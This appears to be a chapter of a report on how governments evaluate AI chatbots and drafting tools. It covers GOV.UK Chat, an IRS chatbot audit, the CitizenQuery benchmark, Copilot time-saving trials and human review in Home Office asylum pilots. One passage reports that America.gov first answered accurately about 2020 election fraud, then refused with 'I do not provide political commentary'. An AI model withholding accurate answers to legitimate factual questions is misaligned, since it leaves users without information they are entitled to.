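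User satisfaction has not risen with accuracy. In 2023, just under 65% of those surveyed were satisfied, compared with 64% after the app pilot. The share who found the chatbot useful went from nearly 70% to 73%. The later percentages match 29 and 33 of the 45 people who answered the app survey, too few for small changes to be meaningful, but there is no sign that users noticed a great improvement. Speed could be one reason, since GDS chose accuracy over speed when it selected models, and satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. It is also unclear how much time the chatbot saves. GDS presented it as a faster way to get answers when announcing the pilot results. According to the transparency record, private beta users found it faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to GOV.UK's ordinary search.

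### Two chatbots of the US government

Chatbots had trouble with users' wording before they used language models. In December 2021, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced a chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It does not use generative AI. Users click through menus or type a search term, and it returns a prepared response. The agency's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), tested both routes in March 2025. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that 29 of 206 menu paths (14%) had responses that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a form without instructions. Of 53 search terms, 44 (83%) got an inadequate response or were not recognised. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms returned computer code.

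A tester who used only the menus would have concluded that the chatbot worked reasonably well. The auditors chose the 53 terms, so real users may have done somewhat better or worse, but the difference between menus and search is large enough to matter. The Spanish version had no search box, so its users avoided the failed searches but were limited to the menu options.

The IRS could not have noticed these problems from its own data because it had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy or effectiveness. At the end of each session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had been helpful and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service." IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. Officials had nevertheless credited automated chatbots with reducing demand for telephone help, but the auditors found no analysis to support this claim.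 Statistics on the related live chat, in which taxpayers write to a member of staff, were also unreliable. One entry listed an employee as handling 603 conversations at once, although the system allows only three. The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations and began to correct the chatbot's faulty responses.

America.gov, the federal chatbot launched on 29 September 2026, uses current language models. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. President Trump promised that people could "simply ask" for what they needed and get an answer immediately. On the first day, AFP asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and the chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered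 the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections," according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

Legum calls this censorship. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and the White House did not immediately comment on that. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that on 30 September some users were still getting answers about the election while others got refusals. A change could have been reaching users gradually, or the chatbot could have been inconsistent, as MyCity's had been. Replacing the first reply with the second would barely change an accuracy figure based only on answers, because the first was accurate and the second contained no error.

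The site also promises "simple answers only from official government sources." In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), a doctor at CBS News asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported both right and wrong answers. Restricting a chatbot to official sources does not guarantee accurate answers. GDS scores faithfulness to the retrieved pages separately from factual accuracy, but it checks both against GOV.UK. If an official page is wrong or out of date, a chatbot that repeats it faithfully will pass both checks.

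### General chatbots on government questions

People also ask commercial chatbots about benefits and taxes, and the chatbots rarely decline to answer. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), none of the 11 general models tested declined more than 1.6% of the questions. The researchers used a language model to generate 22,066 questions and expected answers from GOV.UK pages. They tested seven of the models on 7,355 questions and OpenAI's four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. Each question came with a short instruction, and in a second run with three examples as well.

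The scoring combines accuracy and completeness. Software splits the expected answer into separate facts and the model's answer into separate claims, and another language model checks which claims the expected answer supports. Precision is the share of the claims that have support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, with a maximum of 1. The final score is

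2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the expected answer has ten facts and a model makes eight claims, all supported, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and the score is 0.89.

The ranking again depends on whether the headline figure is the median or the mean. In the run without examples, OpenAI's o3 had the highest median score (the score of the middle answer), at 0.96, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.92. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest mean, at 0.87, while o3's was only 0.81. A typical answer from o3 was better, but its worst answers were bad enough or frequent enough to lower its mean considerably. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public should probably care more about the bad answers, which the median does not reflect. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are little guide to current ones.

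The score is also a poor test of completeness, because it counts supported claims whether or not they concern different facts. Majithia and colleagues adopted it partly so that a model could not do well by repeating one correct fact, but a model that restates two of ten expected facts in ten claims would get full marks for recall. This matters in practice because the models wrote long answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 made nearly 17 more claims per answer than there were facts in the expected answer, and its median score required at least 86% of the claims in an answer to be supported. In answers that long, there would normally be more supported claims than expected facts, so either many claims overlapped or the small checking model accepted claims too readily. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and found little overlap and good agreement with human judgement, which counts against both explanations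 and leaves the high scores hard to explain.

The low refusal rate matters when judging the Government Digital Service's claim that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. GDS gives no figures for the assistants. Suppose an assistant answers 99% of questions and gets 85% of its answers right. It would be less accurate, but 84% of the people asking would get an accurate answer, compared with 79% for GOV.UK Chat. It would also give a bad answer to 15 people in 100 instead of nine. Which of the two serves the public better depends on how much harm a bad answer does, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

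### Why tests before launch miss these failures

Test questions usually have answers, but real users also ask about things that no page covers, or about their own case. The CitizenQuery researchers generated every question in their benchmark from a page that contains the answer, so a perfect chatbot would never need to decline or to ask what the user means. GDS's offline tests similarly pair each question with an ideal answer. In the GOV.UK pilots, some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. Three readers of the blog post announcing GDS's results used the comment box to ask for help with an identity check, a letter about a payment for their children and a council tax bill.

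Test questions also tend to be well written. To avoid this, Majithia and colleagues modelled theirs on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, since artificial questions are often stiff and full of keywords. This is an improvement, but people who write forum posts are used to explaining a problem in writing. The auditors in New York found failures by moving one word, and testers who write each question once, in correct English, will miss them. A better method is to take a sample of real questions, rewrite each in several ways, including clumsy ones, and ask every version more than once. This takes little work, because software can do most of the asking. But a team has no real questions before it has users, which is a good reason to run a small pilot and repeat the accuracy test with the questions it produces.

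Monitoring after launch also misses some errors. Staff who grade a chatbot's answers will not see the questions it wrongly refused unless they also sample refusals. Users rarely rate answers, and in New York they did so for about 3% of questions. Someone who follows wrong advice about tips or vouchers has no reason to complain until an inspector or a lawyer contacts them.

Accuracy tests measure a chatbot's answers, not what users do with them. A user may misread a correct answer, or avoid harm from a wrong one by following the link and noticing the mistake. GOV.UK Chat provides links and reminds people to check them, so its safety depends partly on how many people do. In the web pilot, GDS came closest to measuring both the answers and how people used them when it gave 99 people five timed tasks each, but it has not published how many of those tasks ended with the right answer.

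## Time saved and work done with drafting tools

Governments buy drafting and summarising tools mainly because they expect to save staff time. That expectation is a prediction, like a risk listed in a data protection impact assessment, and it counts as a miss if the benefit falls well short. Checking the prediction is harder than it seems, because officials can measure the benefit in several ways, and the easiest is the least useful for judging how much work gets done.

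The fullest government evidence is on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches files the user has permission to open. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers staff in 12 UK public bodies. Two of these bodies also ran their own evaluations, reported in the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) covers an earlier trial in Australia, to which more than 2,000 participants contributed.

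| Trial | Period and licences | Source of the time figures | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government | September to December 2024, 20,000 | Survey near the end, 7,115 replies | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Business and Trade | October to December 2024, 1,000 | 300 one-week diaries and 11 timed sessions | Five people in the timed sessions | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost, depending on the task |
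| Work and Pensions | October 2024 to March 2025, 3,549 | Survey, 1,716 replies | Survey of 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Australia | January to June 2024, about 5,765 | Surveys before, during and after, 831 replies to the last | None | About an hour a day on some tasks |

### Time, quality and productivity

Self-reported time saved is a user's own estimate. Users have to imagine how long the work would have taken without the tool, which is hard if they no longer do the task by hand. Measured task time is found by timing people on the same task with and without the tool. Output quality is how good the finished work is, ideally judged by someone who doesn't know which pieces involved AI. Productivity is the amount of work of a given quality that an organisation gets from each hour of staff time.

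An official who drafts a letter in 20 minutes instead of 40 saves 20 minutes. Productivity rises if she uses that time to write another letter that somebody needs. If her manager then spends 20 minutes correcting the first letter, the gain is lost, but a survey of users would still record the saving.

A comparison group of similar people without the tool helps to separate the tool's effect from everything else that happened at the same time. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) describes a trial that started for 218 staff in the week after the national budget, when their workload may well have been changing anyway. Colleagues without Copilot would have gone through the same change, so researchers could have subtracted it. The Treasury had no such group, and its evaluators acknowledged that they could not attribute changes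 in stress or satisfaction to Copilot.

### How 26 minutes a day becomes two weeks a year

The Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with answers in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

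The analysts then scaled this up to 13 days in a full working year. They did not publish the calculation, but 225 working days of 7.5 hours give the same result:

26 minutes × 225 = 5,850 minutes = 97.5 hours = 13 working days.

People often quote this estimate as "two weeks a year", which slightly understates it, because 13 working days are more than two and a half working weeks.

The assumptions affect the result much more than the rounding does. The calculation depends on users' guesses being correct, and on a saving reported towards the end of a three-month trial recurring every working day of the year. It also applies the average for survey respondents to everyone with a licence. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those people saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the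 respondents, the average falls to about 21 minutes a day per licence, or between ten and eleven days a year. The 60-minute cap could make the estimate too low, since some users may have saved more.

Even if the estimate of 13 days saved is correct, staff may not be able to use all of that time. Users reported saving about nine minutes on communication tasks such as scheduling a meeting, and nine minutes between two appointments can easily go unused. GDS could not establish how staff spent the time they saved. A ministry that cut staff or raised targets based on the 13 days would be assuming that the freed time goes to other work.

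Estimates for single tasks can be even harder to interpret. In the Australian trial, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* chapter reports average perceived savings of 1.1 hours a day on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts and 0.9 on meeting minutes. The savings for all seven activities in its table add up to 5.4 hours a day, most of a working day. The agency calls its figures a likely upper bound, because they are based on staff doing each of these tasks every day.

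### Diaries and timed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade asked licence holders to record, for one week in November 2024, each task for which they used Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

The analysts used these last two answers to correct the savings. Suppose someone spends half an hour making a presentation with Copilot and estimates that it would have taken two hours by hand. The uncorrected saving is 1.5 hours. But if the person threw the slides away, or made them only because Copilot was there, the department counted the half hour as a loss. The correction made a large difference for some tasks:

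| Task | Hours saved, uncorrected | After correcting for unused output | After also correcting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
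| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the average time saved on each type of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a rough total. For each of the 300 diarists, this was about 56 minutes per working day before the corrections and about 24 afterwards. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from output that nobody used and tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. The corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, but this may be a coincidence, and the department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments.

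The department also watched and timed 11 people doing the same fictional tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
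| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot's best result in any of these trials was on the summaries, where its users were three times as fast and also more accurate. Copilot users finished the slide almost eight minutes sooner but with much worse accuracy, so measuring time alone would be misleading. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although diarists had reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

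Each average comes from two or three people, so one skilled or clumsy participant could have produced any of these differences. The Department for Business and Trade rightly treats the sessions as supplementary evidence. But it also concludes that they show similar trends to the diaries, and that bias in the diaries was therefore small. This reads too much agreement into the results, since the department also reports that two of the four tasks conflict with the diaries.

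### Users against non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions did the most to estimate what would have happened without Copilot. It surveyed its licence holders in February 2025 and a sample of other staff in March, matched to the licence holders by grade and business area. The researchers chose their statistical tests before collecting data, which prevented them from trying many comparisons and reporting only the favourable ones. They then used regression to estimate the difference between the two groups while holding other measured characteristics constant.

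The estimated saving was 10 minutes a day before any adjustment. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health raised it to 11 minutes. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes, which became the headline figure.

An increase is surprising, because enthusiasts might be expected to exaggerate the benefits. Allowing for enthusiasm would then shrink the estimate, as it did for job satisfaction. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks when they don't have Copilot, perhaps because they like to experiment or refine their emails. That is possible, but the department measured interest in AI only after months of use, by asking people to recall how they had felt beforehand. Users who had come to like Copilot may have remembered being keener than they were, which could make the adjustment distort the estimate. This can't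 be checked, because there was no survey before the trial. The safest reading is that the estimate lies between 10 and 19 minutes, depending on the adjustment.

It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measure. The researchers asked about eight routine tasks and estimated a saving for each, from nine minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searches. These estimates average about 19 minutes and add up to 155, so the 19-minute figure looks like an average saving per task, although the Department for Work and Pensions presents it as the daily saving across all eight. If it is per task, someone who did all eight every day would save more than two and a half hours. But only 30% of users, when asked directly, put their daily saving above one hour, so the task estimates are probably too high, at least as a guide to a whole day.

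Staff satisfaction with the quality of their own work also rose by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. The department reports this as an improvement in work quality, but nobody marked the work itself.

### What happened to the saved time

Most users believe they put the saved time to good use. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who reported how they used it had spent some of it on other work, and around 60% on improving quality or on planning. In Australia, about 40% of users reported moving time to more valuable activities. Some interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade did so too, while others went to training sessions or took lunchtime walks, which may be good for staff but are not the benefit a business case promises.

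The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Productivity may still have changed, because the department had not made it a key aim of the evaluation and collected little data on it. It spoke to only six colleagues without Copilot, who had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. The Australian Treasury likewise found no clear evidence of better work outcomes in its 14-week pilot.

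Managers could in principle provide a more independent view. About 65% of the Australian managers surveyed after the trial saw a positive effect on their teams' efficiency and quality. But according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, 61% of managers in an earlier survey could not confidently recognise Copilot's output, which makes it hard to credit the tool for good work. At the Australian Treasury, 63% of users reported a positive effect on how they worked, compared with 41% of the managers who replied.

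A direct test of productivity would count finished work, such as letters answered or briefings accepted without corrections, in teams with and without the tool. None of the four evaluations did this. Such a test would be easiest where the work is uniform, but the Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in jobcentres.

### What staff and sponsors had expected

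None of the four evaluations compares its result with a pre-trial forecast of minutes saved. The Department for Work and Pensions recorded its expectations in summer 2024 in a "theory of change", a document that explains how a project is supposed to produce its effects. The department expected less time on routine tasks, lower stress and faster completion of projects, particularly for less experienced staff. The survey results broadly match the expectation about routine tasks, but the department had not specified how much time it expected staff to save, so a saving of two minutes would have matched as well as one of 20. The evaluation did not measure how quickly staff completed projects.

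The *Employee-related outcomes* chapter from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency compares what 330 staff expected from Copilot with what they reported after using it. Agreement that it would bring, or had brought, a benefit fell for almost every benefit, by 32% for spending less time on email and by 54% for attending fewer meetings. Only the belief that Copilot improved the quality of their work rose slightly. The agency attributes the declines partly to marketing that had promised large time savings. Yet 77% of the same people were still optimistic about Copilot at the end, so general enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether a tool delivered what its users had hoped for.

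The gap was wider at the Australian Treasury. After the trial, 59% of respondents said that Copilot had helped with at most a quarter of their workload, while only 6% had expected so little beforehand, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn't treasured by Australian government*. Some of this difference may come from the wording, because the first survey asked how much of their work could benefit from "automation", and the second asked more narrowly how much had benefited from Copilot's automation. But the share of respondents who felt negative about using Copilot also rose, from zero before the trial to 21% afterwards.

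The Australian Treasury nevertheless calculated that a mid-level official would have to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence. The 26 minutes a day reported in the UK survey is ten times that over a working week. A tool can therefore disappoint most of its users and still seem worth its price. But the 13 minutes cover only the licence, not the hours spent on training and support, and the Treasury did not measure how much time its staff saved. The calculation also assumes that staff use the time for more valuable work, which was hard to show in the trials.

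### Extra tasks and unexpected beneficiaries

Several results had little to do with doing the same work faster. In the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade, the average saving on editing fell from 1.6 hours to 0.4 once analysts allowed for tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. An ordinary time survey could easily count such a task as a large saving because it would have taken hours by hand, even though nobody would have spent those hours on it.

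The department counted all the time spent on extra tasks as a loss, which is arguably too harsh. Minutes of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have recorded may help a colleague who missed it, or they may be an unneeded document that several people feel obliged to read. The diaries can't be used to distinguish these cases because they cover only the writer's time, not the value to readers.

The other surprise was that Copilot helped some users with disabilities, neurodivergent users and people whose first language is not English. In interviews at the Department for Business and Trade, a user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said that Copilot had "levelled the playing field". A user with a hearing disability said they no longer had to concentrate every second of a meeting for fear of missing something. Another, whose first language is not English, said Copilot had made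 their writing more professional and raised their career ambitions. Neurodivergent users, such as people with ADHD or dyslexia, were also more satisfied than others in the diary study, and more likely to recommend Copilot.

The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference in satisfaction only just passed a lenient threshold that chance alone would cross in one test out of ten, and the department ran 14 such tests on groups with health conditions or disabilities. The evidence for people who are not native speakers is anecdotal. The benefit for neurodivergent staff is more credible because it also appeared in the other trials. The Government Digital Service heard from users with dyslexia and dyspraxia who found writing much easier, and the Australian Treasury described gains for neurodivergent staff, part-time staff and people who had been away with medical conditions.

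The Australian Treasury called these benefits unanticipated, but the Department for Work and Pensions had expected something similar, since its theory of change mentioned more inclusive meetings for part-time staff and colleagues with additional needs. The average number of minutes saved does not reflect these benefits. A tool that saves most people little time but makes the job much more manageable for a few may be worth buying for those few. The Treasury suggested that staff facing such barriers could get licences first.

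### Would later models and practised users do better?

Defenders of Copilot argue that early trials understate its benefits because the technology improves quickly and people need time to learn it. An older Australian test illustrates how quickly results can become outdated. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, had Amazon Web Services test whether a language model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes the test, in which Meta's Llama2-70B had to pick out recommendations, mentions of ASIC and calls for more regulation from five submissions, with page references.

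Five ASIC employees marked the summaries without knowing that an AI model had written some of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 points (81%) and the model's scored 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors found that the model missed key points and included false information, and generally agreed that its output could create more work. ASIC pointed out that testers had spent only one week optimising the model and its instructions, and expected later models to do better.

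About a year later, in the timed sessions at the Department for Business and Trade, staff with Copilot wrote more accurate summaries than staff without it. This fits ASIC's expectation but does not prove it, because ASIC tested a model working alone, while the British participants could correct Copilot's output. ASIC's result is now of historical interest only and is little guide to current models.

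Microsoft's own advice supports the argument about practice. The company recommends waiting two to three months after adoption before analysing the effects, and one of its representatives told the Australian Treasury, whose whole trial lasted 14 weeks, that learning to use Copilot well takes up to 12 weeks. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*, an article on the results of the wider Australian trial, Puthucode also stresses training. He manages Microsoft's public-sector business in the region and writes of "significant productivity gains", while the evaluators wrote of "perceived" improvements.

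The trials give mixed evidence on whether practice increases the time saved. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its users about five months after its trial began, later than the cross-government survey. Averaging their direct estimates as the Government Digital Service did would give about 37 minutes a day, compared with 26 in the cross-government survey. Practice could explain the difference, but so could a keener group of users. At the Australian Treasury, by contrast, the share of respondents who used Copilot less than once a week, or not at all, rose from 24% to 40% over four surveys. Few people answered these surveys, but the trend suggests that some staff gave up before they had much practice.

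It is still unclear whether newer models would do better. The Department for Work and Pensions evaluation, published in January 2026, covers the Copilot of early 2025 and cautions that newer versions may perform differently. The poor results in Excel and PowerPoint are particularly likely to be out of date. Better models are less likely to settle whether the time saved leads to more work getting done, because even a much better model cannot determine what an official does with a free half hour. A department could test both questions by giving practised staff a current model, repeating the timed tasks with far more than 11 people, and counting the work that their teams complete over the following months.

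## Human review as the safeguard

Checking a drafting tool's output takes up some of the time the tool saves, but officials rely on those checks to keep errors out of letters and decisions. Many assessments also rely on human review, usually called "human in the loop". Assessors name a serious risk, such as false statements in a summary, and then treat it as controlled because a person will look at the output before anyone acts on it.

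The argument is that the system will sometimes be wrong, but a person reviews what it produces, so its errors won't reach the public. This depends on four premises about the reviewer:

1. The reviewer can see the error.
2. The reviewer has time to look for it.
3. The reviewer knows better than the system on the point where it is wrong.
4. The reviewer is free to overrule the system.

If any of these is false, errors get through, whether the reviewer is a caseworker reading a summary or an officer checking a fraud referral. Even if all four are true, the reviewer still has to make the effort to check. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias, and they don't have to be lazy to do it. If a tool is right nine times out of ten, most checks find nothing, and people tend to check less when it seems pointless.

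Assessors who rely on human review as a safeguard are predicting how staff will behave. They can test that prediction before launch, just as they can test the software.

### The UK government's toolkit on hidden risks

Government Communications, which supports the UK government's press and publicity staff, has explained in detail why human review can fail. In November 2023 it began a pilot of its own AI writing tool, Assist, which became the first generative AI tool approved for use across government. Staff in more than 200 organisations now have it. While extending Assist, the team looked for problems that software tests would not reveal, and published its method as *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025).

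A hidden risk, in this sense, is an unintended consequence that goes unnoticed until it becomes a serious problem. In one of the toolkit's imagined cases, a manager called Sarah uses an AI tool to score job applications. Her employer requires her to check every score before shortlisting, but has made the training optional. The scores and the short reasons beside them look plausible, and Sarah assumes that her employer would not have provided an unreliable tool, so she changes nothing. This may harm nobody if only one manager does it, but if every manager does, any bias in the tool affects all of the organisation's recruitment.

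The team concludes that people struggle to oversee AI without enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority or confidence to challenge it. These three conditions correspond to the last three premises above. Sarah's case also illustrates the first, because bias against a group is hard to see in a single application.

Government Communications also cites research on judges who reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations, and reports that 90% of human overrides added bias instead of reducing it. These judges erred by rejecting the algorithm's recommendations, which is the opposite of automation bias, so a high number of overrides does not prove that the review is good. The toolkit's own scenarios are thought experiments, so they show how oversight could fail but not how often it has failed with Assist.

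### The Home Office asylum pilots

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published its evaluation of two AI tools for asylum claims in April 2025, five weeks before the toolkit appeared. The officials who decide these claims, called decision-makers, have to read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages and check the department's policy notes on the country the person has fled. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise the transcripts. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises passages from the country notes.

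The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of each tool, with a comparison group of decision-makers who worked without it.

| | Summarising tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
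| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

The 23 minutes saved are 32% of the time the comparison group spent reviewing transcripts, so that group must have taken about 72 minutes per case and the group with summaries about 49. With the policy search tool, decision-makers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Staff logged their own cases, and the department chose available units, which may not have been typical.

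Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from both groups and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion in each group and attributed none of the faults to the summarising tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool had made decisions noticeably better or worse.

Of the 26 people who answered the survey about the summarising tool, only 42% felt that it gave them the right amount of information, and six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Two of the 39 respondents for the policy search tool (5%) lacked confidence in it. Ministers and campaigners have since quoted the 23% without mentioning how few people it represents.

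### Why the pilot could not test the safeguard

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, or about 30 summaries based on the number of cases logged. Staff handled those cases in the usual way.

This was a sensible way to protect the people whose claims were in the pilot, but it meant that decision-makers saw only summaries the specialists had already approved. The pilot therefore could not show whether a decision-maker would notice that a summary had left out an arrest or confused two dates, because the specialists had removed the summaries in which they found such flaws. For the same reason, the finding that decision quality was unchanged applies to the tool and the screening together.

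The 23-minute saving is the difference in time taken by two groups of decision-makers, so it does not include the time specialists spent screening summaries. If a specialist needed ten minutes to compare a summary with a long transcript, the net saving would be 13 minutes.

The specialists may also have missed some flaws. Technical specialists at the Home Office also check ordinary asylum decisions, and senior caseworkers assess the quality of those checks. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that in the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots, senior caseworkers found the checks on decisions satisfactory in only 28% of their assessments. Checking a summary is a different and probably easier task, but the 9% should be read as covering only the flaws that specialists found, and the true share may be higher.

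The department investigated over-reliance by asking users about it. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summarising tool felt that a summary had influenced their decision. They also thought that it could not have, since it did not replace any stage of the process, but this is an inference from the rules rather than an observation of what they did.

Interviews are weak evidence on this question because people often don't notice what has influenced them. In Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight, students who tried to ignore an outcome they had read gave answers almost as distorted as those of students who didn't try. Decision-makers also have a reason to deny relying on a summary, because the rules require them to read the full evidence.

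The Home Office could have tested human review directly. It had about 30 summaries that its specialists had rejected. It could have given these to decision-makers with the transcripts of closed cases, mixed in some good summaries, and counted how many flaws appeared in the draft decisions. No real claimant would have been at risk. The timed Copilot sessions at the Department for Business and Trade come closer to such a test, although that was not their purpose. Copilot users produced less accurate slides and data analysis, which suggests that they let some of its errors through, but the groups were too small to provide more than weak evidence.

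### How many errors a good reviewer lets through

Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries and 90 of them are flawed, as in the pilot. Reviewers who catch 80% of the flawed ones find 72 and let 18 through:

90 × (1 − 0.80) = 18.

If reviewers catch only half, 45 get through. The pilot provides no estimate of the catch rate, so anywhere from 0 to 90 could get through.

An average catch rate can also hide which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose half of the 90 summaries contain a false statement and the other half leave out something important. Reviewers might catch 95% of the false statements, since these may contradict the transcript, but only 65% of the omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The average is still 80%, but about 16 of the 18 summaries that get through have something missing.

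Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. If two people each independently catch 80% of the flawed summaries, only 4%, or about four in this example, get past both. But if both look for false statements and neither looks for omissions, the second mostly finds what the first already found.

Eighteen flawed summaries may lead to fewer than 18 wrong decisions, because some of the flaws will concern minor details and a decision-maker who reads the transcript may decide correctly without noticing the mistake in the summary. Decision-makers also overlook things when they work without AI. Officials therefore need to estimate how many more wrong decisions are made with AI summaries than without them, and they can't do that without knowing the catch rate.

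### The four premises in an asylum unit

Tuckett, the independent inspector of the UK's borders and immigration system, examined how the Home Office's asylum units worked in the second half of 2025. The inspection report is mainly about decision quality and mentions AI only briefly, but it can be used to test each premise because it describes the conditions in which decision-makers are supposed to catch a tool's errors.

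Decision-makers are more likely to notice an error if they already know the case. In a survey for the inspection, 73% said that their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who holds the interview also decides the claim. That person may remember an arrest that the summary leaves out, but a colleague who takes over the case can't. Such handovers happen easily in units with high staff turnover, and 42% of decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025. The pilot summaries made checking harder for everyone because they did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left the references out to keep the tool simple. Some users said that the missing references were also why they saved little time.

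The weakest assumption behind human review is that staff have time to check. Tuckett found that managers emphasised targets for the number of cases far more than quality, and raised those targets in July 2025, by which time all units had the policy search tool. The inspection does not link the two, but if a department raises targets to use up the time a tool saves, its staff have less time for checking. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered, 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level, and 84% thought that senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Discontented staff may have been more likely to reply, but none of the core units was meeting its quality target, which also suggests a problem.

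Many decision-makers lacked the experience to spot the tool's mistakes. In 2023, the Home Office quickly recruited more than 800 of them without assessing whether they could analyse evidence or write decisions. People who left typically did so after about 11 months, and 44% of those surveyed had never had a mentor. The department notes that new decision-makers take particularly long to search for country policy. They therefore have the most to gain from the search tool, but are also the least likely to notice when it gets the policy wrong.

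Even an expert can check a policy summary only against the note behind it. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026) points out that the country notes are themselves summaries, and that the department is slow to update them. A decision-maker who opens the full note, as the rules require, can find the tool's mistakes, but the note won't show that conditions in the country have changed since it was written.

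The last premise is the most secure because a decision-maker can ignore a summary without anyone's approval. But they then lose the time it would have saved, which matters to someone with a target to meet. Inspectors also frequently heard that managers dismissed staff concerns about stress and workload. This may discourage staff from reporting a bad summary, even though they can still disregard it.

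The inspection also weakens one of the pilot's reassuring results. In the year to March 2025, only 51% of sampled decisions met the department's standard for satisfactory quality, and 7% were both unsatisfactory and probably wrong. With so many faults from other causes, a small harmful effect of the tools would be hard to detect, especially as the Home Office did not publish how many decisions it had sampled in the pilots. But the poor results also support giving decision-makers better help, which could include reliable summaries.

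### What happened after the rollout

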